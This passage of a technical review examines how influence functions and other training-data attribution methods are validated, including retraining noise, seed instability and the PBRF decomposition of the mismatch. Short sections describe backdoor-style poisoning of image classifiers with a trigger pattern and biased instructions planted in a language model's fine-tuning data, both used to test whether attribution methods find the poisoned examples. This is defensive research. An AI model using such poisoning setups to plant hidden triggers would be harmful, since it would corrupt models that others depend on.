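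Removing the examples with the highest training loss also changes the test. These examples tend to have large gradients, but they are not necessarily the ones that most influence the chosen query.

The experiment is therefore only a loose replication. It gives good evidence that last-layer influence scores on a tiny dataset do not depend much on the size of the network, which is useful because some researchers calculate scores for the last layer alone. It provides little evidence about the original claim, which concerned whole networks. An exact repeat would need little compute by the standards of the field, since the basic Iris network has only about 40 parameters.

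### Larger networks

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Epifano and colleagues trained a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13, all with a weight decay of 0.001. They chose examples in the original way, removing the 40 with the largest absolute scores. Only the small network on MNIST had a significant Spearman correlation. The correlation fell sharply as the number of parameters increased, and Bayesian networks lost the advantage they had shown on Iris.

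They describe this as consistent with the original study, which is fair for MNIST. On CIFAR-10, however, Basu and colleagues had found Spearman correlations of 0.69 for LeNet and 0.63 for VGG13, with the same weight decay and the highest-loss query. Correlations that large are well above chance for 40 images, so the repeat found worse agreement on CIFAR-10 than the original did.

The last-layer scores might explain the difference. Epifano and colleagues do not say whether they retrained whole networks on these two datasets or only the top layers. If they retrained whole networks, the scores left out every change in the earlier layers, which could lower the correlation. If they retrained only the top layers, the loss was convex, so non-convexity cannot explain the collapse. The more likely causes would then be the approximate solver, incomplete training or noise in the retraining.

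### Repeats and significance tests

Basu and colleagues report no statistical tests of the effects of width and depth on Iris, so the complaint is fair on that point, but not for the study as a whole. They trained the small MNIST network and LeNet from several random initialisations and report in an appendix that the correlations with retraining varied only a little. Their CIFAR-100 experiment also used several initialisations. These repeats show that some of the correlations were reproducible, but they do not test whether accuracy falls with depth.

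With 50 runs per setting, Epifano and colleagues should have been able to detect a drop as large as the original one, from 0.82 to 0.56, so their non-significant result is decent evidence against a large width effect, but only for the last-layer version of the experiment. If the correlation has a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs, the difference between two averages of 50 runs has a standard error of 0.06, and a drop of 0.26 is more than four standard errors. The drop would be easy to miss only if the standard deviation were about 0.65 or higher, which is very large for a quantity that must lie between −1 and 1. A test for a steady trend would have been more sensitive, because a one-way analysis of variance ignores the order of the widths.

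Epifano and colleagues report their statistics less carefully than the number of runs would suggest. In the caption to their main Iris figure, they call the Bayesian networks "significantly better" than the other methods in almost all cases, but also report no significant difference "between correlation values for any of the model types". This could mean that the types of network did not differ, which would contradict the claim about Bayesian networks, or that the sizes did not differ within each type, which would leave that claim without a reported test. They also give the p-value as above 0.05 in the caption but above 0.5 in the text. Both are non-significant, but a p-value of 0.06 would hint at an effect, unlike one of 0.6.

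*f-INE*, published three years after the repeat of the fragility experiments, takes the demand for statistical testing further by treating influence estimation itself as a hypothesis test under the randomness of training.

### What Spearman correlation leaves out

Epifano and colleagues base their case against Spearman correlation on two plots. In the first, for a network with five hidden units on Iris, the estimated and measured effects match closely apart from their scale. In the second, for a fully connected network with 128 hidden units on MNIST, they differ widely. The absolute Spearman correlation is about 0.85 in both. They conclude that Spearman correlation can mislead because the relation between estimated and measured effects is not always monotonic, meaning that one does not always consistently rise or fall with the other.

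That explanation does not fit the example. Spearman correlation is high only when a relation is close to monotonic. If the scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the measured effects rise and then fall, as in 1, 3, 5, 4 and 2, the correlation is 0.3. The 0.85 on MNIST is an absolute value, so the scores put the effects in either mostly the right order or mostly the reverse order.

The better explanation is that ranks discard the values. Lost scale is part of this, but Epifano and colleagues set scale aside when they judge the Iris match to be good. Ranks also hide a constant shift, and a curved relation in which a few effects are far larger than the scores suggest. Suppose five examples have scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and measured effects of −1, −2, −3, −4 and −5. The order is perfect, so the Spearman correlation is 1. Yet by their scores, all five examples are helpful, while removing any of them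 lowers the loss. The Pearson correlation is also 1, so switching to it would not solve the problem. A shift of this kind is plausible on MNIST, because continued training can change the loss on the query by a similar amount whichever example is removed.

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, use cosine similarity instead. It is the sum of the products of the paired values, divided by the product of the two lists' Euclidean lengths. Unlike Pearson correlation, it doesn't subtract the averages first. For the five examples above it is −0.64, which reveals the wrong signs. It ignores an overall difference in scale, but Wei and colleagues consider it more demanding than Pearson correlation. Their results were qualitatively similar when they repeated their comparisons with Spearman correlation.

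Even if the criticism of Spearman correlation is right, it cannot explain the low correlations that Basu and colleagues found for deep networks, because in the MNIST example the Spearman correlation is too high for such a poor match. Basu and colleagues also reported Pearson correlations, and for ResNet-50 on MNIST those are as low as the Spearman ones.

Spearman correlation can understate accuracy when a few effects are large and the rest are so small that noise scrambles their order. This may have happened with LeNet on the highest-loss MNIST query, where the Pearson correlation was 0.83 and the Spearman correlation was 0.51. Epifano and colleagues do not make this argument, although it would support their position better.

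The right measure of accuracy depends on how the influence estimates will be used. Finding the ten most helpful examples requires only the correct order. Determining whether deleting an example would improve a prediction requires the correct sign, and determining by how much requires the correct scale as well.

### Warm-start retraining as a reference

Both studies used warm-start retraining. Epifano and colleagues argue that nobody has shown it to be a valid substitute for retraining from scratch on large datasets. As evidence, they plot the loss on the query during retraining, which settles smoothly on Iris but jumps sharply on MNIST. They take the jumps to mean that the model has left the minimum where training ended. If so, the retrained model is no longer at the nearby minimum that the influence function describes.

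They present the Iris network as the convex case and the MNIST network as the non-convex one, but both have a hidden layer. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, gives different parameters with exactly the same loss. If the loss were convex, all parameters on the line between those two settings would have a loss at least as low, and in general they do not. The Iris problem is convex only because the hidden layer stays fixed during retraining, and the MNIST problem would also be convex if only the top layer were retrained.

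A simpler explanation for the jumps may be that the MNIST runs used random batches, as training on 60,000 images normally does. The loss on one image would then move up and down even near a minimum, whereas Iris training progresses smoothly because it uses all the data at each step. Either way, the plots give reason to doubt the MNIST reference, but they do not show how far warm-start results differ from cold-start ones, because Epifano and colleagues did not compare the two.

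Basu and colleagues retrained models both from the trained parameters (a warm start) and from scratch, and found only a small distance between the two sets of final parameters. They also correlated the influence scores with the effects measured by each method and got similar correlations. They concluded that warm-start retraining closely approximates retraining from scratch.

This check is weaker than it sounds. The distance between the parameters needs to be small compared with the change caused by removing one example, and that change is tiny. Similar correlations also do not prove that the two references agree. If the scores correlate at 0.9 with both references, the references must correlate at 0.62 or higher with each other. If the scores correlate at only 0.3 with both, the correlation between the references could be anywhere from −0.82 to 1. The check is therefore informative where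 influence functions work well but nearly uninformative in the disputed cases, where they fail.

Testing by retraining from scratch is also unlikely to cover the largest models, since Basu and colleagues say it takes a lot of computation even for networks of moderate size. They also had doubts about the reference for ImageNet. The average size of the loss gradient was 20.18 for their ResNet-50 and 15.89 for a standard pretrained one, so their model was about as close to convergence as a typical one. Even so, further training changed the loss on individual images considerably.

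Cold starts would probably give lower correlations than warm starts, because influence functions describe something closer to a warm start. The criticism is strongest where it concerns noise, which repeated retraining can reduce.

### The 1/n argument

Epifano and colleagues give another reason why the test fails on large datasets. Removing an example from a training set of size $n$ changes its weight by $1/n$, which is about 0.0067 for the 150 flowers of Iris and 0.000017 for the 60,000 images of MNIST. As $n$ grows, the change in the parameters and the effect on the query both approach zero. They suggest that the influence function, which keeps only the first-order (straight-line) term of the response, may not be precise enough to predict such small effects. They recommend adding a second-order term to account for the bend in the response, and removing examples in groups.

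A linear estimate normally improves as the change in weight gets smaller, because the error shrinks faster than the effect. According to Basu's doctoral dissertation, *Interpreting Deep Learning Models and Unlocking New Applications with It* (2025), when one of $n$ training examples is removed, the first-order term scales as $1/n$ and the second-order term as $1/n^2$, so the second can be ignored in a large dataset. Moving from Iris to MNIST makes the first term 400 times smaller and the second 160,000 times smaller. A second-order correction would therefore hardly matter on MNIST unless the response were extremely curved.

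This reasoning is limited for neural networks because even a tiny change in a training example's weight can move the parameters far along a flat direction of the loss.

The argument explains why the effects measured by retraining are noisy much better than it explains why influence scores are inaccurate. The effect of removing one example shrinks as the dataset grows, but the randomness of retraining need not shrink with it. Suppose the effects vary ten times as much as the noise on a dataset of 150 examples. If the dataset grows to 60,000 and the noise stays the same, the effects will vary only a fortieth as much as the noise. Perfect estimates would then have a correlation of about 0.025 with the effects measured from a single round of retraining, compared with 0.995 on the small dataset. Adding second-order terms to the estimates cannot help, because the measured effects are unreliable.

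Removing groups of training examples enlarges the effect, but second-order group estimates have not made influence functions accurate for neural networks. Basu found that second-order estimates improved on first-order ones for logistic regression, especially for large groups. For a network with two hidden layers trained on MNIST, both kinds underestimated the measured effects and neither correlated significantly with them, though the second-order estimates were marginally better.

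### Whether flawed tests leave any evidence of inaccuracy

Epifano and colleagues conclude that, because the validation methods are flawed, there is no evidence that influence-function explanations are inaccurate or unfaithful to the model. They concede that they could not establish where or why the methods fail. Epifano's dissertation from later that year, *Better Models for High-Stakes Tasks* (2023), goes further and calls influence functions "fairly robust across domains".

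The paper's conclusion is too strong, because a noisy test still gives weak evidence. If Spearman correlation and warm-start retraining were worthless, we would have to discard evidence for accuracy as well as evidence against it. That would include the 50 runs on Iris, which use both, and the close agreement that Koh and Liang found for their small network, which also came from warm starts.

Some of the original results also hold up despite the criticisms. On Iris, Basu and colleagues used the whole dataset at every step, so random batches could not have distorted the measured effects. Yet the scores agreed with retraining far less without weight decay than with it, using the same measure and the same kind of retraining. Noise is a much more plausible explanation for the ImageNet results.

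Wei and colleagues partly test how much better the scores look when the reference improves. They continue training from the final model with one example removed, as in a warm start, but they subtract the effect of continued training itself and average over 100 random orders of the data. Subtracting a run on the full dataset left too much bias, so in their main results they subtracted the average over all the removals instead. They chose the removed examples at random, 100 for each tabular dataset and 50 for each image or text dataset.

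Averaging over more random orders raised the agreement between scores and reference in every case, with most of the gain coming from the first 10 or 20 orders. This supports the suspicion that noisy retraining makes influence functions look worse than they are. But agreement remained limited even after 100 orders, and it was much lower for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and for BERT, a language model, on a sentiment dataset than for small networks on tabular data. Wei and colleagues were surprised that influence functions never agreed with the reference as well as a simple product of gradients did at its best. The product became less accurate as training continued, while the influence functions held steady or improved.

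Some noise may remain after 100 runs, so these figures do not give the exact error of the estimates, but they make it unlikely that the measurement procedure accounts for the whole mismatch.

Basu and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply, and no one seems to have since repeated the Iris experiment with the whole network retrained. In 2025, Basu restated the original findings and the preference for Spearman correlation without discussing the criticisms in the review of related work.

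## Whether the scores survive a change of random seed

Neural network training usually starts from random parameters and uses the data in a random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. If the influence scores also change completely between runs, a user who deletes the top-scored examples and retrains has little reason to expect the predicted result. Comparing scores from two runs does not require retraining without the scored examples as a reference, so this test avoids the dispute over warm starts.

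### Four seeds on two small image tasks

In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, K and Søgaard (2021) trained small convolutional networks with weight decay to tell apart either handwritten 0s and 1s from MNIST (1,000 training images) or As and Bs from CoMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters (about 800). They changed the initial parameters, the order of the data or the batch size, and kept everything else fixed. For each of 200 test images, they scored every training image with two models and correlated the two lists of scores. They repeated this with four seeds, which gives six pairs of models.

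Besides influence functions and leave-one-out retraining, they tested five other methods:

- Ideal TracIn trains on one example at a time and credits each example with the change in the query's loss at the steps that used it.
- Checkpoint TracIn multiplies the gradients of the training example and the query at several saved checkpoints and adds up the products, weighted by the learning rate.
- Representer point selection splits the model's output on the query into one contribution per training example, which depends on how similar the two examples look to the last hidden layer.
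- The gradient dot product is the influence score without the inverse Hessian.
- Gradient cosine similarity is the same product after scaling both gradients to unit length.

The table shows how closely models with different initial parameters agree. The third column is the share of the top tenth of training images that two models have in common, which would be about 10% by chance.

| Method | MNIST, Pearson | MNIST, Spearman | MNIST, top tenth shared | CoMNIST, Pearson | CoMNIST, Spearman |
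|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.043 | 0.037 | 19% | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Influence functions | 0.023 | 0.014 | 26% | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Ideal TracIn | 0.574 | 0.693 | 55% | 0.351 | 0.650 |
| Checkpoint TracIn | 0.782 | 0.830 | 56% | 0.791 | 0.937 |
| Representer points | 0.862 | 0.906 | 62% | 0.628 | 0.897 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.782 | 0.664 | 59% | 0.617 | 0.909 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.955 | 0.867 | 55% | 0.963 | 0.824 |

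Influence-function scores and leave-one-out effects barely agree from one random seed to another. Agreement is hardly better when only the data order or the batch size changes, and the Pearson correlations on MNIST stay below 0.15. The top tenth of the influence scores is slightly more reproducible than the correlations suggest.

The instability of influence functions comes from the inverse Hessian. The gradient dot product uses the same gradients from the same models but leaves out the inverse Hessian, and its Pearson correlation on MNIST is 0.782, compared with 0.023 for influence functions. K and Søgaard inverted the Hessian exactly and noticed that small changes in the damping altered the scores a lot. Directions with almost no curvature probably dominate their scores, and those directions differ from one model to the next. Heavier damping would make the scores more stable, but only by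 making them more like the dot product.

### What an unstable leave-one-out effect does to the tests

If the leave-one-out effects from two seeds have a correlation of 0.043, a test of the accuracy of influence scores against either set depends mostly on which seed the researcher used. K and Søgaard conclude that the leave-one-out effect cannot serve as a gold standard.

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give a formula for the damage. Let $\lambda$ be the variance due to training randomness divided by the variance of the true average effects, and let $R$ be the number of seeds in the average. Then

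$$\text{measured correlation}=\frac{\text{noise-free correlation}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

The estimated $\lambda$ for removing random subsets of the training data was 3.43 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering dataset and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. With one retraining run per subset, the measured correlation for ResNet-9 would be less than half the noise-free one, while BERT's would be only 8% lower.

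Removing single examples is far noisier. Two runs should correlate at $1/(1+\lambda)$, so the 0.043 on MNIST implies a $\lambda$ of about 22. Even a perfect estimate of the average effect would have a correlation of only 0.21 with one run. Raising that to 0.9 would require averaging over about 100 seeds per removed example on MNIST and more than 500 on CoMNIST. These figures are rough because the measured agreement comes from only six pairs of models.

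As an alternative to averaging out the noise, Vary and colleagues measure the spread between seeds for each subset and subtract its contribution from the variance of the effects. On CIFAR-10, this correction with two seeds substantially reduced a bias that remained after plain averaging over 20 seeds. The correction requires a signal large enough to remain after the subtraction, and they tested it on subsets rather than single examples.

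K and Søgaard also object that the leave-one-out effect assumes that the scores of all the training examples add up to the total fall in the query's loss. This argument is weaker, because the effect is the difference between two measured losses, and its definition doesn't require the differences to add up to that total. Their evidence of instability doesn't depend on this objection.

### How many runs one small effect needs

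The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. Suppose that removing an example raises the loss on the query by 0.001 on average, and that the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05. A researcher trains $N$ models with the example and $N$ without it, all with different seeds, and compares the two averages. The standard error of the difference is

$$0.05\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}},$$

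which equals 0.001 when $N$ is 5,000. So it takes 10,000 training runs for the error merely to match the effect, and 40,000 for the effect to be two standard errors from zero. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the general rule that the number of models grows with the inverse square of the precision, and an analysis of every training example multiplies it by the size of the dataset.

Sharing seeds can reduce the number of runs needed. If each model trained without the example has the same initial parameters and data order as a model trained with it, much of the variation cancels. When the two losses have a correlation of 0.99 across seeds, 50 pairs give the same standard error as 5,000 independent runs with the example and 5,000 without it. *LoRIF* used 50 shared seeds for this reason. But sharing seeds cancels only the differences between seeds in the overall level of the loss. K and Søgaard also reused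 the initial parameters when they retrained without an example, and the effects of removing it still disagreed between seeds.

Another way to save runs is to use each one to estimate the influence of many examples. In a method that Hammoudeh and Lowd call downsampling, every model trains on a random part of the dataset, usually 70%, and an example's influence is the difference in average loss between models trained without it and models trained with it. The method's inventors used 4,000 models for MNIST. With the illustrative noise above, that gives a standard error of about 0.0017 for each of the 60,000 training images. This is larger than the effect of 0.001, so the method can only detect larger effects. It also estimates an example's influence on the training procedure as a whole, so it gives little information about any one model.

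### Averaging the scores and finding poisoned examples

As a remedy, K and Søgaard average each score over several models with different initial parameters and data orders, and call the result expected influence. To test it, they calculated the averages for two separate sets of 20 models and correlated them.

Averaging made the stable methods more stable. On MNIST, the Pearson correlation rose from 0.811 to 0.939 for checkpoint TracIn and from 0.896 to 0.995 for representer points. The Pearson correlation for the leave-one-out effect rose from 0.238 to 0.595, but the Spearman correlation reached only 0.130, so a few large effects probably account for most of the gain. On CoMNIST, the correlation for the leave-one-out effect stayed near zero.

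Averaging scores over models did not improve the agreement between influence-function scores on either dataset. On MNIST, the correlation was 0.008 for pairs of single models and 0.005 for pairs of averages. If 0.008 is the true agreement between single models, each average would need about 1,100 models to reach a correlation of 0.9. Averaging therefore helps little with influence functions, the least stable method, at least with an exact inverse and the damping that K and Søgaard used.

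They rejected leave-one-out retraining as a reference and instead tested whether the averaged scores could find poisoned training examples. They added a small trigger pattern to 100 training images of one class and relabelled them as the other class, so that the network learned to misclassify any image with the trigger. For test images with the trigger, the poisoned training images should have higher scores than the clean ones.

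All the averaged scores passed this test on MNIST. On CoMNIST, only the two forms of TracIn and gradient cosine similarity did. Representer points and the gradient dot product failed, although both had Spearman correlations of about 0.9 between seeds on that dataset. Ideal TracIn, which passed, was the least stable of the five rival methods. K and Søgaard conclude that the most stable methods did worst on this task. They count gradient cosine similarity among those methods, which contradicts their own report that it passed on CoMNIST. The conclusion still holds for representer points and the gradient dot product.

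A method can be stable because it ignores most of what differs between models. In a task with two classes, a score that depends mainly on whether the training image and the query have the same label would hardly change with the seed, because the labels never change. It would also be useless for finding a mislabelled image with a trigger. High agreement between seeds therefore doesn't show that a score is useful. Influence functions were unstable and also failed on CoMNIST, so low agreement doesn't show that a score is sensitive to the right things either.

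A method that accurately estimates leave-one-out effects might fail the poisoning test. With 100 poisoned images, the model could still learn the trigger after any one of them was removed, so each image's leave-one-out effect could be close to zero. The test rewards methods that identify the poisoned images as a group, which is what a person cleaning a dataset wants.

### Treating the effect as a distribution

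Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, argue that users need to know the spread of an example's scores as well as their average. In Bayesian statistics, a dataset determines a probability distribution over parameters instead of a single best setting. They treat each training run as a draw from that distribution, so the effect of removing an example is a random quantity with a mean and a variance.

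"A Bayesian Approach to Analysing Training Data Attribution in Deep Learning" tests whether the effect of removing a training image on a test image's loss is distinguishable from training randomness. It trains models from 10 random initialisations, or with 10 random batch orders, and keeps the last five checkpoints of each run, which gives 50 models with each training image and 50 without it. The datasets, 150 training images from three MNIST classes and 500 from CIFAR-10, are small enough to test every pair of training and test images. For each pair, a low p-value means that the average effect is large relative to its spread across the models.

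For a network with two convolutional layers and random initialisations, the p-value of the leave-one-out effect averaged 0.331 on MNIST and 0.692 on CIFAR-10. With fixed initial parameters and random batches, the MNIST average fell to 0.025, so the initial parameters were the larger source of variation. The p-values for influence functions were similar with random initialisations, averaging 0.352 on MNIST and 0.575 on CIFAR-10. The average p-value for gradient cosine similarity was only 0.003 on MNIST, which Nguyen and colleagues call overconfident because a good estimate of a noisy quantity should also be noisy.

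Their p-values are not well calibrated. If no example had an effect, a valid test would give p-values averaging 0.5, but some of their averages are well above that. This is probably partly because the models with and without an example share initial parameters, while the variance formula also compares models with different ones. The formula also treats the 2,500 pairs of models as independent, although they come from only 10 training runs on each side, which pushes the p-values too low. The p-values are better read as a rough ranking of the settings than as probabilities.

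The claim that larger models are noisier needs similar care. Nguyen and colleagues report that adding a third convolutional layer raised the average p-value on MNIST from 0.025 to 0.370. But their appendix lists the larger network under random initialisations, where the smaller network's average was 0.331, so the extra layer made little difference. Better evidence comes from a pretrained vision transformer, a larger image model, which they fine-tuned from fixed initial parameters. Its average p-value was 0.786, and almost none of its pairs had a clear effect.

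In Nguyen and colleagues' main experiment, the mean influence score did not correlate with the mean leave-one-out effect. The spreads did correlate, so pairs with stable scores tended to have stable effects too. Every experiment with a convolutional network had some low-noise pairs, though usually few. They recommend trusting attribution only for such pairs. A user could calculate the scores for several seeds and discard any that vary too much, which would take much less computation than retraining without each example. This would not make the remaining scores accurate, because even among the low-noise pairs, the scores correlated only weakly with the effects.

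### Influence as a hypothesis test

*f-INE*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, includes the randomness of training in its definition of influence. It compares two harmful training examples. Removing one raises accuracy by 0.1% in every run, and removing the other raises it by 1% in a tenth of runs. The average gain is the same, so it can't show which one to remove. Someone who plans to retrain once should remove the first, while someone who will train many models and keep the best should remove the second.

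The definition compares many models trained with an example to many trained without it. The example's influence is how easily a statistical test could tell from a model's loss on the query which group the model belongs to. If the losses in the two groups follow bell curves with the same spread, this depends only on $\mu$, the distance between the curves' centres in standard deviations. With $\mu=4$, a threshold halfway between the centres misclassifies about 2% of models. The effect of 0.001 in the illustration above corresponds to $\mu=0.02$, and the threshold would misclassify 49.6% of models. By this definition that example has almost no influence, however many runs a researcher uses to measure its average effect.

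*f-INE* proves that the combined effect of many small training updates approaches the bell-curve case under suitable conditions, so it can rank examples by $\mu$ alone. To avoid retraining, the method collects measurements at many points during one run. At each point, it compares the query's gradient with the gradients of a batch that includes the example and a batch that does not. It then looks for the threshold that best separates the two lists of results. It also trains a second model and subtracts its measurements to remove trends, so it requires two runs, although the paper describes it as one. The two lists show how the example's effect varies over the steps of a run. Whether that matches the variation between seeds depends on how well the theorem's assumptions hold.

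The largest experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions that included 50 biased ones about Joe Biden or about abortion. The fine-tuning made the model's answers on those subjects more negative. Over three training runs, the top 20% of the f-INE ranking contained more than 60% of the biased instructions about Biden, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn adapted to language models, and 20% for a random ranking. The relative variation of f-INE scores between seeds was 64% lower than that of LESS scores.

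Some of that reduction may come from how the scores are calculated. Relative variation divides by the average score, so it becomes very large for scores near zero. Choosing the threshold with the largest $\mu$ tends to push scores away from zero, even when the two lists come from the same distribution. The recall of biased instructions is therefore better evidence, but that experiment compared f-INE only with LESS, so it doesn't show how influence functions would compare on a language model. On MNIST with 20% of the labels wrong, f-INE found 3.83% more of the mislabelled images than influence functions did, and about the same number as TracIn.

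### Error in the explanation or fact about the model

Two models that reach their predictions by different routes may really depend on different training examples. *MAGIC* makes the distinction precise by splitting the expected squared error of a prediction $\hat f$ about a retrained model's output $f$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2+\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\mathbb{E}[f])^2\big].$$

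A better attribution method can reduce the first term. The second term is the variation between training runs, which no method that uses only the dataset can remove. But if the initial parameters and data order are fixed, the second term is zero and the effect of removing data from that run has a single correct value.

With the randomness fixed, the effect of removing training data is sometimes predictable. *MAGIC* differentiated through all of training and predicted the losses of a ResNet-9 after the removal of random 1% subsets with a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the existing methods it tested. When predictions are this accurate, differences in scores between seeds reflect differences between the models rather than estimation error. But in *MathaMAGICal*, scores for the whole training run of a language model with 86 million parameters had a correlation of only 0.17 to 0.22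 with the results of retraining, even after clipping to prevent numerical overflow. In a larger model, scores for stretches of 100 steps reached 0.86 to 0.99. Fixing the seed makes the effect well defined, but over a long run it may still be too sensitive to small changes for a linear estimate to capture.

K and Søgaard's correlations compare seeds with each other, so they cannot show whether the instability of influence scores is a true property of the models or an error in the scores. Testing this requires comparing each model's influence scores with the leave-one-out effects for the same seed. Agreement would mean that the instability is a property of the models, while disagreement would mean that it is an error in the scores and that the leave-one-out effects are similarly unstable by coincidence. The scores' sensitivity to damping suggests that error plays at least some part, since damping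 changes the scores without changing the model.

A method's overall accuracy can be stable even when its individual scores are not. *dattri* (2024), which presents a software library for data attribution, trained models with five seeds and tested how well several methods predicted the effect of training on random subsets of the data. Accuracy varied little between seeds, except for methods that were barely accurate. A benchmark can therefore rank methods reliably even when the same method identifies different influential examples for each model.

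Scores averaged over seeds are suitable for choosing the next model's training data, and they are more useful with a measure of spread. Mlodozeniec and colleagues aim to predict the whole distribution of outcomes. When a deployed model makes a mistake, averaging its scores with those from other seeds could hide the training example responsible. Checking that model's own scores by retraining requires its original initial parameters and data order, so a developer who wants to run this check has to save both.

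## Which question the estimates answer: splitting the mismatch into parts

Bae and colleagues retrained networks from scratch without one example, using the same initial parameters and data order, and the influence scores still did not match the measured effects. To find out why, they built a sequence of models between full retraining and the influence-function estimate. Each model adds one of the formula's simplifications, so the difference between consecutive models measures how much mismatch that simplification causes.

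### Five steps from retraining to the estimate

The chain begins with a cold start, which retrains the model from its initial weights without the removed example. Next is a warm start, which retrains from the already trained weights. The distance between the two results is the warm-start gap, which is zero if the loss is strictly convex. If the loss has many minima, gradient descent tends to settle in one near its starting point. Suppose a model has two weights that start at 0, and two training examples that each depend on one weight and fit perfectly when that weight is 1. Training brings both weights to 1. If the second example is then removed, no remaining example depends on the second weight, so a cold start leaves it at 0 and a warm start leaves it at 1. Removal therefore appears to have a large effect under a cold start and none under a warm start.

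The proximity gap comes from damping, which acts as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters $\theta^s$. The chain therefore includes a warm start with this penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$, added to the training objective.

The non-convergence gap is the part of the retraining effect that comes from finishing training that stopped early. Bae and colleagues remove it by replacing the training loss with a term that $\theta^s$ already minimizes, which gives the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

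Linearisation error arises because the formula extrapolates linearly from the trained parameters. For this step, the chain replaces the network's outputs with linear functions of the parameters and the loss with a quadratic. Solving the resulting problem gives exactly the influence-function estimate with a damped Gauss-Newton Hessian.

Solver error is the difference between that solution and the output of an approximate method such as LiSSA. Stopping LiSSA's recursion early also biases the estimate, much as extra damping does.

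Bae and colleagues use the word "error" only for the parts that come from linearisation and the solver. They call the other three parts "gaps" because each is the difference between the correct answers to two different questions.

### The proximal Bregman response function

For training example $i$, let $y$ be the output of a model with parameters $\theta$ and let $y^s$ be the trained model's output. The Bregman divergence between them is

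$$D_i(\theta)=L_i(y)-L_i(y^s)-\nabla L_i(y^s)^{\top}(y-y^s).$$

This is the height of the loss above a tangent drawn at the trained model's output. If the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are, the height is never negative, and it is zero when the output has not changed. The PBRF for removing example $z$ is

$$\theta_{\text{PBRF}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i(\theta)-\frac1n L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2 .$$

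The sum of divergences penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data. For squared error and cross-entropy, it amounts to training on the same inputs with the trained model's predictions as the labels. The term $-\tfrac1n L(z,\theta)$ represents the removal by rewarding a higher loss on $z$. The last term, the damping penalty, keeps the parameters near their trained values. Without the removal term, the trained model minimises this objective even if more training would have improved it.

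Example $z$ also appears in the sum, where its loss cancels the loss in the removal term and leaves only the tangent. The PBRF therefore holds the predictions on the other examples in place while pushing the prediction on $z$ in the direction that raises its loss, and it pushes harder the worse the trained model fits $z$.

The Gauss-Newton Hessian is exact for the PBRF objective because each divergence has zero slope at the trained model's output, and the network's own curvature enters the second derivative only when multiplied by that slope. *Steering by Influence* (2026), a paper on weighting data to steer a model's activations, therefore treats the damped Gauss-Newton estimate as the exact influence for the PBRF. The estimate is exact for the rate of change as an example's weight varies, but using it to predict the effect of removing a whole example still introduces linearisation error.

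Suppose that in the four-number model, training stopped at $\theta=5$, the removed number is 10, the damping is 0.5 and LiSSA stops after two steps.

| Model | $\theta$ | Distance from the row above | Part of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 2 | | |
| Warm start | 2 | 0 | Warm-start gap |
| Warm start with penalty | 3.2 | 1.2 | Proximity gap |
| PBRF | 4 | 0.8 | Non-convergence gap |
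| Linearised PBRF | 4.17 | 0.17 | Linearisation error |
| LiSSA estimate | 4.18 | 0.01 | Solver error |

The estimate misses the retrained model by 2.18, and only 0.18 of that is error in approximating the PBRF.

Wei and colleagues suggest correcting the estimate for unfinished training instead of changing the reference. Their formula adjusts the removed example's gradient for the change that further training on the full data would cause. In the four-number model without damping, this changes the estimated move from $-1.25$ to $-1.5$, which is the estimate at the true minimum. They left the correction out of their main experiments to stay consistent with earlier methods.

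### Which parts are largest

For each setting, Bae and colleagues trained a base network and removed 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. They trained each model in the chain that starts from the trained parameters for half as long as the base network, and the cold-start model for one and a half times as long. They measured each part of the mismatch as the average distance between the outputs of two neighbouring models on the training set.

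The experiments covered logistic regression on two medical datasets, multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, or fully connected networks) with two hidden layers, an eight-layer autoencoder that compresses and reconstructs digit images, four convolutional networks, and a two-layer transformer language model trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearisation error | Solver error |
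|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| MLP, Concrete | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| MLP, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
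| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

In every neural network, the three gaps together are far larger than the two errors, which come from linearisation and the solver, although the proximity gap is sometimes tiny. The errors are largest in the transformer, the setting closest to a modern language model, where they make up about 5% of the total.

These distances may make the estimates look more accurate than they are. Removing one example from thousands should barely change the PBRF, since two of its terms keep the model close to its starting point, so an estimator that always predicted no change would also be close to it. The gaps, by contrast, include every change that further training makes to the model's outputs. A fairer test compares the errors with the effect of removing the example, and correlations come closer to doing that.

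Some of the warm-start gap may also be noise. The cold start follows the base network's data order only for the length of the base training, and small differences can grow during training. A second cold start on the full data would have measured the gap with no example removed. For the MLP on MNIST, the average warm-start gap was 0.208 ± 0.732, so a few of the 20 removals probably account for most of it.

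### Correlations on MNIST

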